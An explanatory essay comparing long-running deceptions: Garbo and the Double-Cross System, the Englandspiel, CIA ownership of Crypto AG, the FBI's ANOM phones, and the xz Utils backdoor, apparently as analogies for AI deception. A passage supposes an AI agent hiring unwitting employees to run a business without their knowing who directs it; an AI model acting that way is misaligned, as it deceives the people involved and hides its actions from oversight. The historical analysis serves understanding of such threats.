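Garbo was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who hated Nazism and decided to spy for Britain. British officials turned him away three times in 1941, so he offered himself to German intelligence in Madrid, planning to deceive it. He wrote his reports in Lisbon with the help of a guidebook, some reference works and a few magazines, while the Germans thought he had gone to London. He had never been to Britain, and his handlers apparently did not know enough about Glasgow to notice the mistake when he wrote that men there would do anything for a liter of wine.

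MI6 brought Pujol to London in April 1942, and MI5 paired him with a Spanish-speaking officer, Tomás Harris. They wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each, in the long-winded, fanatical style Pujol had already adopted in Lisbon. The innocent visible text concealed a second message in secret writing. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the two men had invented 27 sub-agents by 1944, including a talkative American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist who led a group of fascists in Swansea.

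The usual figure of 27 comes from Harris, who gave it in 1946. It seems to be a running total, not the network's size at any one time, because Garbo had disposed of Agents 1 and 2 before Agent 3 became his deputy. The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations* gives no number but describes a wide network reporting from Britain, North Africa and Canada.

Masterman came to think that notional agents were better than real ones for deception. An invented man could live wherever the plan needed him and have improbable adventures, and nobody could arrest or bribe him. When the Germans wanted a report from the Isle of Wight, which a real spy could hardly have entered, Harris and Pujol told them that a notional agent, a daring young Venezuelan, had crossed in secret. They described the crossing in great detail. Harris admitted that the story read like a spy novel, but the Germans believed it and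 thought more highly of the Venezuelan afterward.

#### Accurate reports that arrived too late

Garbo's letters let MI5 send the Germans important truths with little harm to the Allies. In November 1942, shortly before the Allied landings in North Africa, one of his agents correctly reported that a convoy had left the Clyde painted in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 had the letter postmarked well before the landings but timed it to arrive after them. The Germans apologized for the delay and called his latest reports "magnificent."

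The letter was convincing because its postmark proved that Garbo had known about the convoy in advance. The Germans blamed the mail for the delay. Garbo began using radio in August 1943, and the trick would have been harder to repeat that way because radio messages arrive at once.

MI5 nevertheless planned something similar for the Normandy landings. On June 5, 1944, Garbo told Madrid to listen for an urgent message at 3 a.m. the next day. He planned to report that troops near Southampton had received their embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and were about to leave for France. That would have given the Germans a few hours' notice at most. The German operator was not listening, so the Germans got no notice, and Garbo's reputation improved further. He told them that if it weren't for his ideals he would give up the work.

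#### The message of June 9

Three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo sent what MI5 considers perhaps his most important message. He said he had met with all his agents, and he asked Madrid to get the report to the German High Command urgently. He claimed that the Allies had 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landings, when they had about 50, and that the First US Army Group, under General George Patton, was still waiting in southeast England. He concluded that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would fall on the Pas de Calais, farther up the coast.

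Much of that army group did not exist. Berlin still praised Garbo lavishly, and on July 29 the Germans told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

### What the agents contributed to Fortitude

Garbo's message was part of Operation Fortitude, the plan to mislead Germany about the invasion. By spring 1944 the Allies could not hide that they were about to attack northern France, so their planners tried to make the Germans expect the attack near Calais and later than it would come, and to keep them expecting a second attack there after the first.

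The double agents were only one means of doing this. Signals units sent radio traffic for divisions that did not exist, dummy landing craft sat in harbors, and the Allies moved real troops and restricted access to parts of the coast. The radio traffic was probably essential. In early 1943 the Twenty Committee considered inventing seven to ten divisions in Britain but thought the agents could not make them believable without supporting signals. Too few people were available to produce the signals, so work on the false order of battle (the list of Allied units and their positions) did not get properly under way until the following winter.

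The best evidence for the agents' own contribution is a German map of Allied forces in Britain as of May 15, 1944, which the Allies later captured in Italy. The map showed the imaginary units, and Masterman wrote that it was based largely on the double agents' reports, especially those of Garbo and Brutus. A captured German booklet also had color drawings of the badges of divisions that did not exist.

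Garbo's message of June 9 is harder to credit with a particular German decision. Soon after it arrived, two armored divisions moved toward the Pas de Calais, and an infantry division under orders to leave the area stayed. But according to captured records of telephone calls, Field Marshal Rommel said on June 9 that the High Command expected a big landing farther up the coast. MI5 notes that Hitler had long considered the Pas de Calais the most likely target. The message therefore probably strengthened a belief the Germans already held.

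Estimates of how many divisions the deception held back also differ. MI5 says that the Germans kept two armored and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August. Masterman counted about seven divisions that the Allies had expected to move to Normandy but stayed for two weeks. He also cited newspaper reports that General Jodl, a senior German commander, put the number at fifteen and said they were there partly to protect launching sites for V-weapons, so some might have stayed without any deception. Masterman would not say whether the agents or the false radio traffic contributed more, and he credited the plan to the staff who had designed it. The official history of wartime intelligence, which MI5 quotes, says only that the divisions held back "really might have tipped the balance."

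The lie lasted partly because so much of the surrounding information was true. Patton's army group at first included a real American army. When its troops reached France, the Germans could confirm from prisoners, whose statements MI5 did not control, that the agents had identified those units correctly. This independent check on the true part of the agents' reports made the Germans readier to believe the false part.

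An agent codenamed Tate used a similar method against German submarines in early 1945. He reported new minefields that did not exist, along with submarine sinkings that were real but had other causes. News of survivors later reached Germany through the Red Cross and confirmed the losses. After a submarine hit a real mine in roughly the same area, the Germans closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own boats.

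### The Englandspiel

While MI5 was running Germany's agents in Britain, the Germans were capturing British agents in the Netherlands. These agents worked for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a sabotage service that armed and organized resistance groups in occupied Europe. In November 1941 SOE parachuted a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, and a radio operator, Huub Lauwers, into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested Lauwers in March 1942 and made him transmit to London under their control.

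Lauwers expected London to notice that he had been caught. SOE gave its operators security checks, agreed signs to put in their messages. According to *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024), each operator had a bluff check, which he could reveal under interrogation, and a true check, which he had to keep secret. A message with the bluff check but not the true one meant that the Germans had caught him. Lauwers later testified that his instructions allowed him to cooperate to avoid torture as long as he left out the true check. He left it out, and London carried on as before.

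SOE next told Lauwers to prepare for another agent, who arrived on March 27 and found the Germans waiting. London announced each later arrival by radio and asked for a "reception committee" of resistance members to meet him. German officers or their Dutch helpers posed as the committee, then used the new agent's radio and codes to open another channel. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) reports that the Germans controlled 18 channels by April 1943.

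The deception began with one captured radio operator and grew into a honeypot organization. The Germans invented a Dutch sabotage network that an SOE memo of May 1943 described as having 62 cells and about 420 men, equipped and ready for action. Every new agent and container of weapons showed the Germans that SOE believed them, so they did not need to break London's codes to find out.

#### The missing check

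In 1949 the British Foreign Office gave several reasons why SOE had ignored the missing checks. Poor reception garbled many messages, so SOE often could not tell whether a check was there. Agents also forgot their instructions. Experience elsewhere had led SOE not to treat a missing check as proof of capture.

Each reason might excuse one message or one agent, but the reasons are much less convincing for a whole country's agents over more than a year. The Foreign Office conceded that the warning signs meant little separately but together should have revealed the truth.

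London also made the problem worse by radioing one operator, "You ought to use your security checks," which revealed to the Germans that such checks existed. Lauwers had obeyed his orders, although newspapers later accused him of treason. In 1953 the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament that he did not accept that Lauwers was responsible.

MI6, by contrast, acted on the same sign. The Germans captured one of its operators, Willem van der Reyden, in February 1942 and made him transmit. He left out his security check, and MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*.

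#### Too few mistakes

Leo Marks, who worked on SOE's codes, noticed a different warning sign. Agents in hiding often made mistakes when they encoded messages, and part of his job was to make sense of the results. In late 1942 he realized that messages from the Netherlands hardly ever contained such mistakes. englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, which summarizes his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*, mentions one Dutch operator whose messages were regularly indecipherable, while the others seemed never to make a mistake.

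Marks could compare the Dutch agents with agents in other countries who did the same job under similar pressure. If a free agent garbled, say, one message in ten, the chance of fifty messages in a row without a mistake would be about half of one percent (0.9 to the power of 50). Fifty correct messages would be unremarkable from someone encoding at a desk with no fear of arrest.

A good record cannot rule out a long con, but in this case the record was suspiciously good. The Germans had imitated what a free agent would report but not the conditions he worked in.

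Marks took his doubts to Seymour Bingham of SOE's Dutch section, who assured him that all was well. He then reported to his superiors and urged them not to tell the Dutch section, in case it asked its agents why their checks were missing. In March 1943 two senior officers questioned him about the report, but the drops went on.

In July he had a British station end a message to the Netherlands with HH, short for "Heil Hitler," a common sign-off among German operators. The reply came at once with the same letters. This was a good test because it relied on habit and gave the German operator no time to think about what a Dutch agent would do.

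Much of this rests on Marks's account, published more than fifty years later. In its review of the memoir, The Spectator (1998) reported that his first written warning was missing from the archives. But SOE's own review of the disaster supports the general picture. It found that serious doubts had arisen as early as July 1942 and that SOE had failed to test them.

#### Discovery and losses

Other warnings reached London in 1943. In June MI6 received a telegram saying that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists, but when SOE investigated, it mainly questioned whether the sender was reliable. In August two agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from a prison at Haaren and got word to London through Switzerland that the Germans had penetrated the whole network. When they reached England in February 1944, British officers locked them up in Brixton Prison because they suspected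 that the Germans had sent them.

On April 1, 1944, H. J. Giskes, the Abwehr officer who had run the Englandspiel, ended it with a mocking telegram. He complained that London was trying to do business in the Netherlands without its "sole agents" and promised future visitors the same reception as before.

| Source | Agents sent or captured | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and Becker | 51 Dutch SOE agents captured | Most died at Mauthausen |
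| Lashmar and Staerck | 56 SOE agents sent by October 1943, of whom the Germans met 43 on arrival | 36 executed at Mauthausen, with only 8 of the 56 surviving |
| Hansard (1953) | 54 British agents captured | 47 executed at Mauthausen |

Eden called the figures in Hansard, the record of Parliament, "substantially correct." They may be higher because they cover British agents in general, and MI6 and the escape service MI9 also lost people in the Netherlands. Lashmar and Staerck add that the Germans shot down eleven British aircraft on these missions.

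Some Dutch writers could not believe that SOE had been so careless, and suggested treason or a secret British plan to sacrifice the agents. A 2003 doctoral thesis by Jo Wolters presented the whole affair as a deliberate British deception. In 1949 a Foreign Office official, Ivo Mallet, listed the possible explanations and found stupidity, laziness or carelessness the least unlikely. He was not a neutral judge, and many of SOE's files had disappeared. But anyone arguing for a secret plan would also have to explain why the British kept sending agents and aircraft for so long when the Germans could have learned as much from fewer.

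### Why the handlers kept believing

Any Abwehr officer could recruit and run an agent, and the officer's prestige, and probably his income, depended on how good the agent seemed. When Berlin doubted a double agent, the officer who had recruited him usually became his chief defender. Some officers were also making money from their agents or wanted to keep a comfortable post in a neutral city.

Masterman saw a milder form of this in MI5, where case officers became too attached to their agents. MI5 limited the damage by letting the head of the section and the Twenty Committee overrule the officers.

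In SOE the pressure came from the organization's struggle to survive. MI6 disliked it, the Air Ministry resented lending it aircraft, and the military leadership twice nearly had it abolished. The Spectator's reviewer thought that SOE continued the Dutch drops because it feared that admitting the truth would lose it its place in the invasion. The fear was reasonable, because MI6 did try to absorb SOE when the disaster came out, and only Churchill's support saved it, according to the historian David Stafford. SOE's leaders therefore stood to suffer immediately if they discovered the truth, while the harm from delay fell on the agents.

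Neither the Germans nor SOE had a good second source to check their agents' reports against. The Germans had no free spies in Britain to compare with the controlled ones, and they were so satisfied with Garbo's many reports that they stopped trying to send more spies. SOE learned about its Dutch network almost entirely by radio from the network itself. Officials of the exiled Dutch government might have noticed something odd, but SOE would not let them read the original telegrams.

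A false report did not necessarily expose an agent, because his handlers could usually find an explanation that was easier to accept than the idea that he had been deceiving them for years. MI5 expected the Germans to stop trusting any agent who warned of an invasion of Norway that never came. Instead, the Germans decided that the Allies had changed their plans, or that an honest agent had mistaken dummy landing craft for real ones.

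Two cases show how strongly the Germans trusted agents whom MI5 controlled. In May 1944 an agent codenamed Bronx telegraphed her bank in Lisbon for £50 to pay her dentist, which was code for a landing in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No such landing took place, yet in March 1945 the Germans sent her a new list of coded sums and asked her to warn them again in the same way. MI5 also ran one agent badly on purpose, hoping the Germans would see through him and conclude that its other agents were genuine, but they continued to trust him.

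SOE also explained warnings away, and it could have dismissed any suspicion in the same way. It blamed missing security checks on careless agents and treated outsiders who reported arrests as unreliable. When two agents escaped to tell London what had happened, SOE and the other services wondered whether the Germans had let them go. This suspicion was reasonable, since the Germans might well have sent false escapers. It was odd mainly because SOE had been so much less suspicious of the radio messages.

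### Was German intelligence unusually weak?

One objection is that the Double-Cross System worked only because the Abwehr was incompetent. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, a long study of the case, examines how German intelligence could have been deceived so completely. Masterman himself wrote that some Abwehr branches were gullible and inefficient. The service was also politically divided, and by 1944 some of its officers expected Germany to lose and wanted to change sides. Masterman warned that Britain had been extraordinarily lucky and should not expect such luck again.

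But Masterman thought the Germans were at least equal to the British in the techniques of espionage. They trained and rewarded their agents well, and in their last message to Tate, sent hours before Hamburg fell in May 1945, they assured him they had delivered his suitcase to his sister. He rejected the idea that the British were clever and the Germans stupid, and gave more weight to the German officers' personal interests and to the difficulty of spying in an enemy country at war, where people are suspicious and the police check everyone's papers.

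The Englandspiel is better evidence against the objection than anything Masterman wrote, because there the Abwehr was the deceiver. Van der Mandele, in an article on the affair, suggests that psychologists would call SOE's failure "tunnel vision" rather than stupidity. He notes, citing the historian M. R. D. Foot, that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans were operating their agents' radios. MI5's years of experience with captured operators did not help SOE much, because MI5 shared its methods with as few people as possible and SOE was a separate service, worried about its own rivals.

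SOE's later conduct also suggests that incompetence was not the main problem. In early 1944 it replaced the head of its Dutch section. When flights resumed that spring, it dropped agents "blind," with no reception committee, according to an official history transcribed by englandspiel.eu, so the new agents no longer depended on someone in the Netherlands whom London could not see. Giskes's men still caught two of them and made them transmit. Both put deliberate mistakes in their messages, and The Independent's *Blunders behind enemy lines* reports that this time London understood the warning.

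## Crypto AG and ANOM: secure-communications companies owned by their customers' adversaries

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it in 1970. ANOM sold encrypted phones to criminals, and the FBI ran it from its launch until June 2021. In both cases, the agencies read messages that customers had paid to keep secret.

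The owners of Crypto AG and ANOM had to maintain only one lie, that the product was secure, and their customers supplied the intelligence themselves. MI5's officers, by contrast, had to write each of Garbo's reports and keep it consistent with the last.

Most of the evidence about Crypto AG's owners comes from two secret histories, one that the CIA completed in 2004 and one that German officials compiled in 2008. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reported on both after the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained them. The histories give the view of the people who ran the operation and present it as a triumph. In its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, accepted the CIA history as authentic but found some of its details about Switzerland false.

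### How the CIA came to own Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, had designed a portable cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he developed a better one, which briefly defeated American codebreakers. US officials feared that governments around the world would buy it. In 1951, over dinner with his friend William Friedman, a leading American cryptologist, Hagelin agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved. Other customers would get older, weaker machines, and the United States would compensate him for the lost sales.

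Under this agreement Hagelin withheld good machines from some customers, but he did not sabotage any. That changed when electronic circuits began to replace gears in the 1960s and he needed outside help to keep up. In 1967 the company released its first all-electronic model, the H-460. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had designed all of the machine's inner workings.

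By then Hagelin was nearly 80, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million, each paying half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the purchase behind shell companies and bearer shares, whose registration documents don't have to name an owner. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

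Like the Soviet secret police with the Moscow monarchists, the two agencies took over an organization that others already trusted. Secrecy let them keep the company's worldwide customers, which *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring) describes as a key part of their success. The building phase mostly came before the purchase, in the decades when Hagelin was earning his reputation. Sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975.

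### The weakened machines

An electronic cipher machine of this kind combines a message with a long stream of characters that looks random. The recipient's machine produces the same stream and uses it to recover the message. An NSA analyst, Peter Jenks, saw that a clever designer could make a stream that looked endless but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The machines did not send out their keys, and anyone without the NSA's skills would still have had trouble reading the messages. The NSA still had to intercept each message, but the weakness sometimes cut the time needed to decode it from months to seconds.

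Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. The CIA and the BND often disagreed about which governments counted as friendly. The Americans wanted to spy on all but their closest allies, and the targets included NATO members Italy, Greece, Spain and Turkey.

Crypto AG had more than 120 customer countries according to Miller, and over sixty according to Dobson and colleagues. Saudi Arabia was the largest customer in 1981, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq and Libya. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. According to the CIA history, American codebreakers could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's communications.

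The two owners also split the company's profits. Each year the BND handed over the CIA's share in cash in an underground parking garage. The operation paid for itself for many years, as had the much smaller Maoist party run by the BND's Dutch counterpart. By the mid-1990s, though, the company needed US government money to stay in business.

The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company had ties to the West. They had no proof, but if they were wrong, they would lose only the use of one foreign supplier. Their caution did not protect them completely. The CIA history suggests the Americans still learned a great deal about them from what other governments wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

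### Employees who did not know

Crypto AG had around 400 employees at its peak, and only a few would have known about the secret operation, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss authorities file criminal complaint against encryption firm*. A salesman who believed in his machines could recommend them sincerely, without having to remember a cover story. A customer who questioned him or looked into his past would have found an ordinary Swiss businessman.

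The engineers were harder to deceive because their work brought them close to the secret. They often asked why an outside body was supplying the algorithms the machines used to scramble messages, and why they could not correct obvious flaws. Managers let them believe that the designs came from Siemens, the German company advising Crypto.

Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had long suspected that Crypto AG was cooperating with German intelligence, went to Damascus several times to deal with Syrian complaints and apparently fixed the machines without permission. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and in 1977 the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger. The CIA was furious because it would have preferred to keep him quiet on the payroll. The episode also shows that the owners had a good way to detect when a customer's machines became secure, since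 the NSA would notice that it could no longer read the customer's messages.

The following year Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting." She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested one of the machines and became convinced they could break its code by comparing just 100 characters of a scrambled message with the original. Caflisch later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. The company built fifty machines with it before managers intervened, then sold them to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

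Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted." They took this to mean that the German government restricted the company's technology. The statement was true, and it gave them a much less alarming explanation for the flaws than the real one.

In 1979 the agencies also recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and the company made him its scientific adviser. He met secretly with American and German codebreakers every six weeks and brought their designs back to the engineers, few of whom felt able to challenge someone of his standing. The owners wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that the company could blame on human error if anyone found them.

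### Why suspicion did not end the operation

In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research and development, who may have been Frutiger, told Swiss police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in 1979 the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one from a neighboring country. A year later the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user documentation.

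This check was independent, but it failed mainly because a mismatch between a circuit and its manual could be either sabotage or a mistake.

In 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentina concluded that the British had obtained secret messages through its machines. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and said that the NSA had probably broken an outdated device for scrambling speech, but that Argentina's main Crypto machine was "unbreakable." The Argentines kept buying. Widman had explained the leak as a smaller failure, much as the Germans had come up with their own explanations for Garbo's errors.

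US President Ronald Reagan gave customers another warning in 1986. After a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman in West Berlin, he publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines and grew more worried about its own. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, while he was visiting Tehran.

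Iran held Bühler for nine months and released him after the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. He could not reveal who owned the company because he did not know. Iran resumed buying the machines almost immediately. Miller gives no reason, but Bühler's ignorance may have made the company look innocent.

He was suspicious when he came home, and after the company dismissed him he took his story to the press. In 1994 he appeared on a Swiss television program that also featured Frutiger, whose identity was concealed. Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner as chief executive, went on television to deny allegations he knew were true. According to the CIA history, Grupe's performance may have saved the operation.

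Swiss police questioned Bühler again that year, along with 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could report alleged tampering, and the rest had heard only rumors. The police also tried to find out who owned the company, but could trace its ownership only to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. In their final report, in May 1995, they conceded that they had not identified the true owners. Two years later, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarizing the inconclusive investigation. The letter could have helped the company reassure nervous customers.

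Switzerland's foreign intelligence service could have told the police who owned Crypto AG. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, it had reliable information from the autumn of 1993 that American and German intelligence owned the company. But it also wanted to exploit the company's weak machines, so it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence services behind the company. The CIA did not control the Swiss service, but both benefited from keeping the secret.

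During the Bühler affair, the Swiss defense minister was worried enough to ask specialists whether the army's equipment was secure. But Crypto AG appears never to have sold Switzerland a weak machine, so even a thorough inspection of the army's machines would have revealed nothing about the ones it sold to Iran.

The publicity led at least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, to cancel or suspend their contracts. The BND grew afraid to continue and agreed in September 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million, although Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994. The CIA kept the company until 2018, according to current and former officials. The company's value declined in those years mostly because strong encryption software became widely available, rather than because of press reports. When the full story came out in 2020,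 Schneier's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* called it "not new news."

Many governments never got around to replacing their machines. Changing suppliers might not have helped, since the CIA had secretly bought a second encryption company and was supporting a third. Governments that discovered the problem had little reason to announce it. Swissinfo observed that the countries under surveillance stayed particularly quiet in 2020, since commenting would have meant admitting negligence.

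That silence misled others, including Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who bought the company's international business in 2018. He had heard the allegations but thought they were "just rumors." The company's contracts with foreign governments reassured him, because he assumed those governments had tested the machines thoroughly. If each customer reasoned as Linde did, the company could gain many customers without anyone having tested the machines adequately.

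### ANOM

In 2018 the FBI dismantled Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that supplied encrypted phones to criminals, and then built ANOM to replace it. An informant in the Phantom Secure case had been helping to develop a new encrypted device, and he gave the prototype to the FBI, according to Criminal Legal News. The FBI ran ANOM with substantial help from the Australian Federal Police.

ANOM phones encrypted messages but also sent a copy of each one to a server in a third country, which regularly passed the data to the FBI under an international agreement. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, compared this to a blind carbon copy in email (*FBI’s Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, 2021). Messages still reached their intended recipients, so the copying caused no fault that users could notice.

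Criminals did most of the selling. Courthouse News reported from court papers that distributors described the phones as "designed by criminals for criminals" and that a six-month subscription in the United States cost about $1,700. Australian media reported that undercover agents gave an early phone to Hakan Ayik, then Australia's most wanted fugitive, who recommended ANOM to his associates without knowing who ran it. Police officers could hardly have made such a recommendation convincingly. The distributors also provided real customer service. When police seized a phone, its owner's associates could ask a distributor to erase it remotely.

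ANOM gained customers when police acted against competing services. European investigators broke up EncroChat in July 2020, and the FBI dismantled Sky Global in March 2021, after which demand for ANOM rose sharply. Security Magazine's *US and Australian law enforcement hack into app* describes moving Sky's criminal customers to ANOM as a deliberate part of the operation. Users who left a compromised service to protect themselves moved to one that the police had controlled from the beginning. Crypto AG's customers had made a similar move in the late 1960s, when they replaced mechanical machines with electronic ones that the NSA found easier to read.

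By June 2021 distributors had sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries, and the FBI had collected more than 27 million messages. The police then ended the operation themselves. More than 9,000 officers searched over 700 places in two days and made more than 500 arrests, bringing the investigation's total to 800. They had also seized more than eight tons of cocaine and 250 firearms.

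Unlike the owners of Crypto AG, the FBI wanted the deception to become public eventually. It needed the messages for prosecutions, and the acting US attorney in San Diego said officials hoped to destroy confidence in the whole encrypted-phone industry. While the service was still running, police used the messages to act on more than 150 threats to people's lives, each time risking that users would wonder how the police knew.

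US prosecutors charged 17 alleged distributors, all foreign nationals living outside the US. The prosecutors' office reported in *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering* that all eight defendants extradited by then had pleaded guilty. Defendants in Australia and Europe have disputed whether courts may use the messages as evidence.

### How a company differs from a false person

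Anyone who tried to meet Garbo's Venezuelan could have discovered that he was invented. Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, could visit its headquarters, question its staff and use its machines for years, and everything they saw would have been real. The rigged part was small and technical, and most of the people they met could not have identified it.

The two phases of a long con, building trust and exploiting it, also overlapped. When a customer sent a message on a rigged Crypto machine or an ANOM phone, it reached its recipient, but the company's owners could read it too, so they could exploit the customer's trust while keeping it. A customer's good experience was also weak evidence that a device was secure, because a rigged machine delivered messages as reliably as a secure one. The harm appeared elsewhere, perhaps as a lost battle or an arrest, which the customer could blame on something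 other than the machine.

An AI agent that needed human identities could hire unwitting employees, who could open bank accounts, sign contracts and meet customers without knowing who was directing the business. But those employees might become suspicious. Crypto AG needed engineers good enough to build a convincing product, and several of them worked out that something was wrong.

Customers had a better chance of detecting the deception by examining the product's design or the company's ownership than by judging the sales staff. Caflisch and Spoerndli found the weakness in the design, and Swiss specialists found and repaired flaws in several types of cipher machine, though with help from their intelligence service. Disclosure rules would have exposed the ownership only if they revealed who was behind the Liechtenstein shareholders, which the Swiss police had failed to establish.

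## The xz Utils backdoor and AI accounts that build reputations in open-source software

Anyone can read open-source code and suggest changes to it, whereas Crypto AG's customers could not see how the company had designed their machines. Volunteers maintain most open-source software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and some programs that run on a huge number of computers have had a single unpaid maintainer.

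A newcomer starts by proposing a change to the code, called a patch or, on the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request. A maintainer reviews the change and merges it into the project if it is good enough. A contributor who keeps sending good changes may eventually receive commit access, the right to change the code without anyone else's approval. Some contributors later become maintainers and publish releases, the packaged versions that Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora pass on to their users. Projects generally judge people by their work and do not ask for identity documents, so a contributor can rise from newcomer to maintainer under an invented name.

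### Jia Tan and xz Utils

An attacker using the name Jia Tan built a reputation at xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, had designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and still maintained the software as a hobby. Nearly every Linux system had a copy, and some systems loaded part of it into the program that handles remote logins, so anyone who controlled xz might be able to get into those machines.

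Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch on October 29, 2021. By late April 2022, Collin had merged four of Jia Tan's patches, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), which reconstructs the events mostly from public emails and code changes.

On April 22 someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that another patch was still waiting. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in the future. Kumar then wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it but that the community wanted more, and suggested that Collin consider handing over one of the two versions. On June 29 Collin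 wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already."

Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets. Brian Krebs, a security journalist, observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in stolen data. Because the repeated complaints came from separate accounts, Jia Tan could stay patient and helpful and look like the obvious solution.

Cox thinks the pressure worked. It probably helped, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived, and he gave his own limited time and Jia Tan's private help as the reasons. He also handed over control gradually. Jia Tan had commit access by December 30, 2022, six months after the last of these complaints, and published a first release in March 2023. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the xz website to a service the attacker controlled. According to his statement on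 the Tukaani website, Collin kept sole control of the project's main site and its original code repositories, which he used to distribute clean code after the attack. He has promised an article on how the backdoor got in, but it has taken much longer than he expected.

#### Useful work as cover

Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes one by one and marked nearly all of them as sound in his notes on the Tukaani website. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a study of malicious contributors, reports that most of the legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the code.

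MI5 had to work out which truths it could give the Germans without serious harm. Jia Tan's operator didn't have to make that choice, because fixing a bug in xz revealed no secrets and did nothing to protect the eventual victims. The operator was also unlikely to run out of harmless bugs to fix.

Jia Tan was really doing a programmer's job and made ordinary mistakes. Collin's notes mention a memory leak, various typing errors and a fault that Jia Tan introduced in January 2023 and that stayed in the code until November. Leo Marks suspected SOE's Dutch agents because of their lack of mistakes, but the same test would not have exposed Jia Tan.

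It is hard to tell when the building phase ended. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an early analysis of the attack, flagged a change from November 2021 as suspicious but could not establish whether it was related to the backdoor. Cox points to June 2023, when an otherwise unknown "Hans Jansen" sent patches that later helped the attack but could have been an innocent attempt to make xz faster. Collin dates the first change that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. A reviewer watching closely in 2023 might have found nothing to justify an accusation.

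#### The backdoor and its discovery

On February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan added hidden malicious files to the project, and published a release containing the backdoor the next day. The files did nothing without activating code that was only in the release packages, which Jia Tan had built and signed, so the attack depended on the right to publish releases.

The attacker next had to get the new version into Linux distributions. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about updating, and Hans Jansen reappeared to ask Debian to do the same, with support from more accounts that had no other history. The attacker had some reason to hurry because a developer had proposed, apparently by coincidence, a change to another program that would have defeated the attack, and testers were reporting errors in xz. Jia Tan published a false fix for the errors as a distraction and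 replaced the faulty backdoor files the next day.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because remote logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time. The logins were delayed by about half a second, according to *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026). Freund at first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's copy (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He warned the distributions privately on March 28 and the public a day later, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

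Freund's discovery began when he happened to notice how long logins took. This was an independent check, because login times did not depend on Jia Tan's reputation or on anything Jia Tan had told Collin. But Freund might have noticed nothing if the backdoor had been better made.

#### Who was responsible

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan, and Mastronardi argues that nobody may ever do so. The Intercept (2024) described the operation as sophisticated and meticulous, and many people suspect a government. But patience and skill are weak evidence of a government's involvement, since a criminal group or a determined individual could have both.

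Some investigators looked for clues in the time zones recorded with Jia Tan's changes. Collin offers ordinary explanations for the oddities. One supposedly suspicious change, for example, carried Collin's name because he had written much of it and Jia Tan had credited him by agreement.

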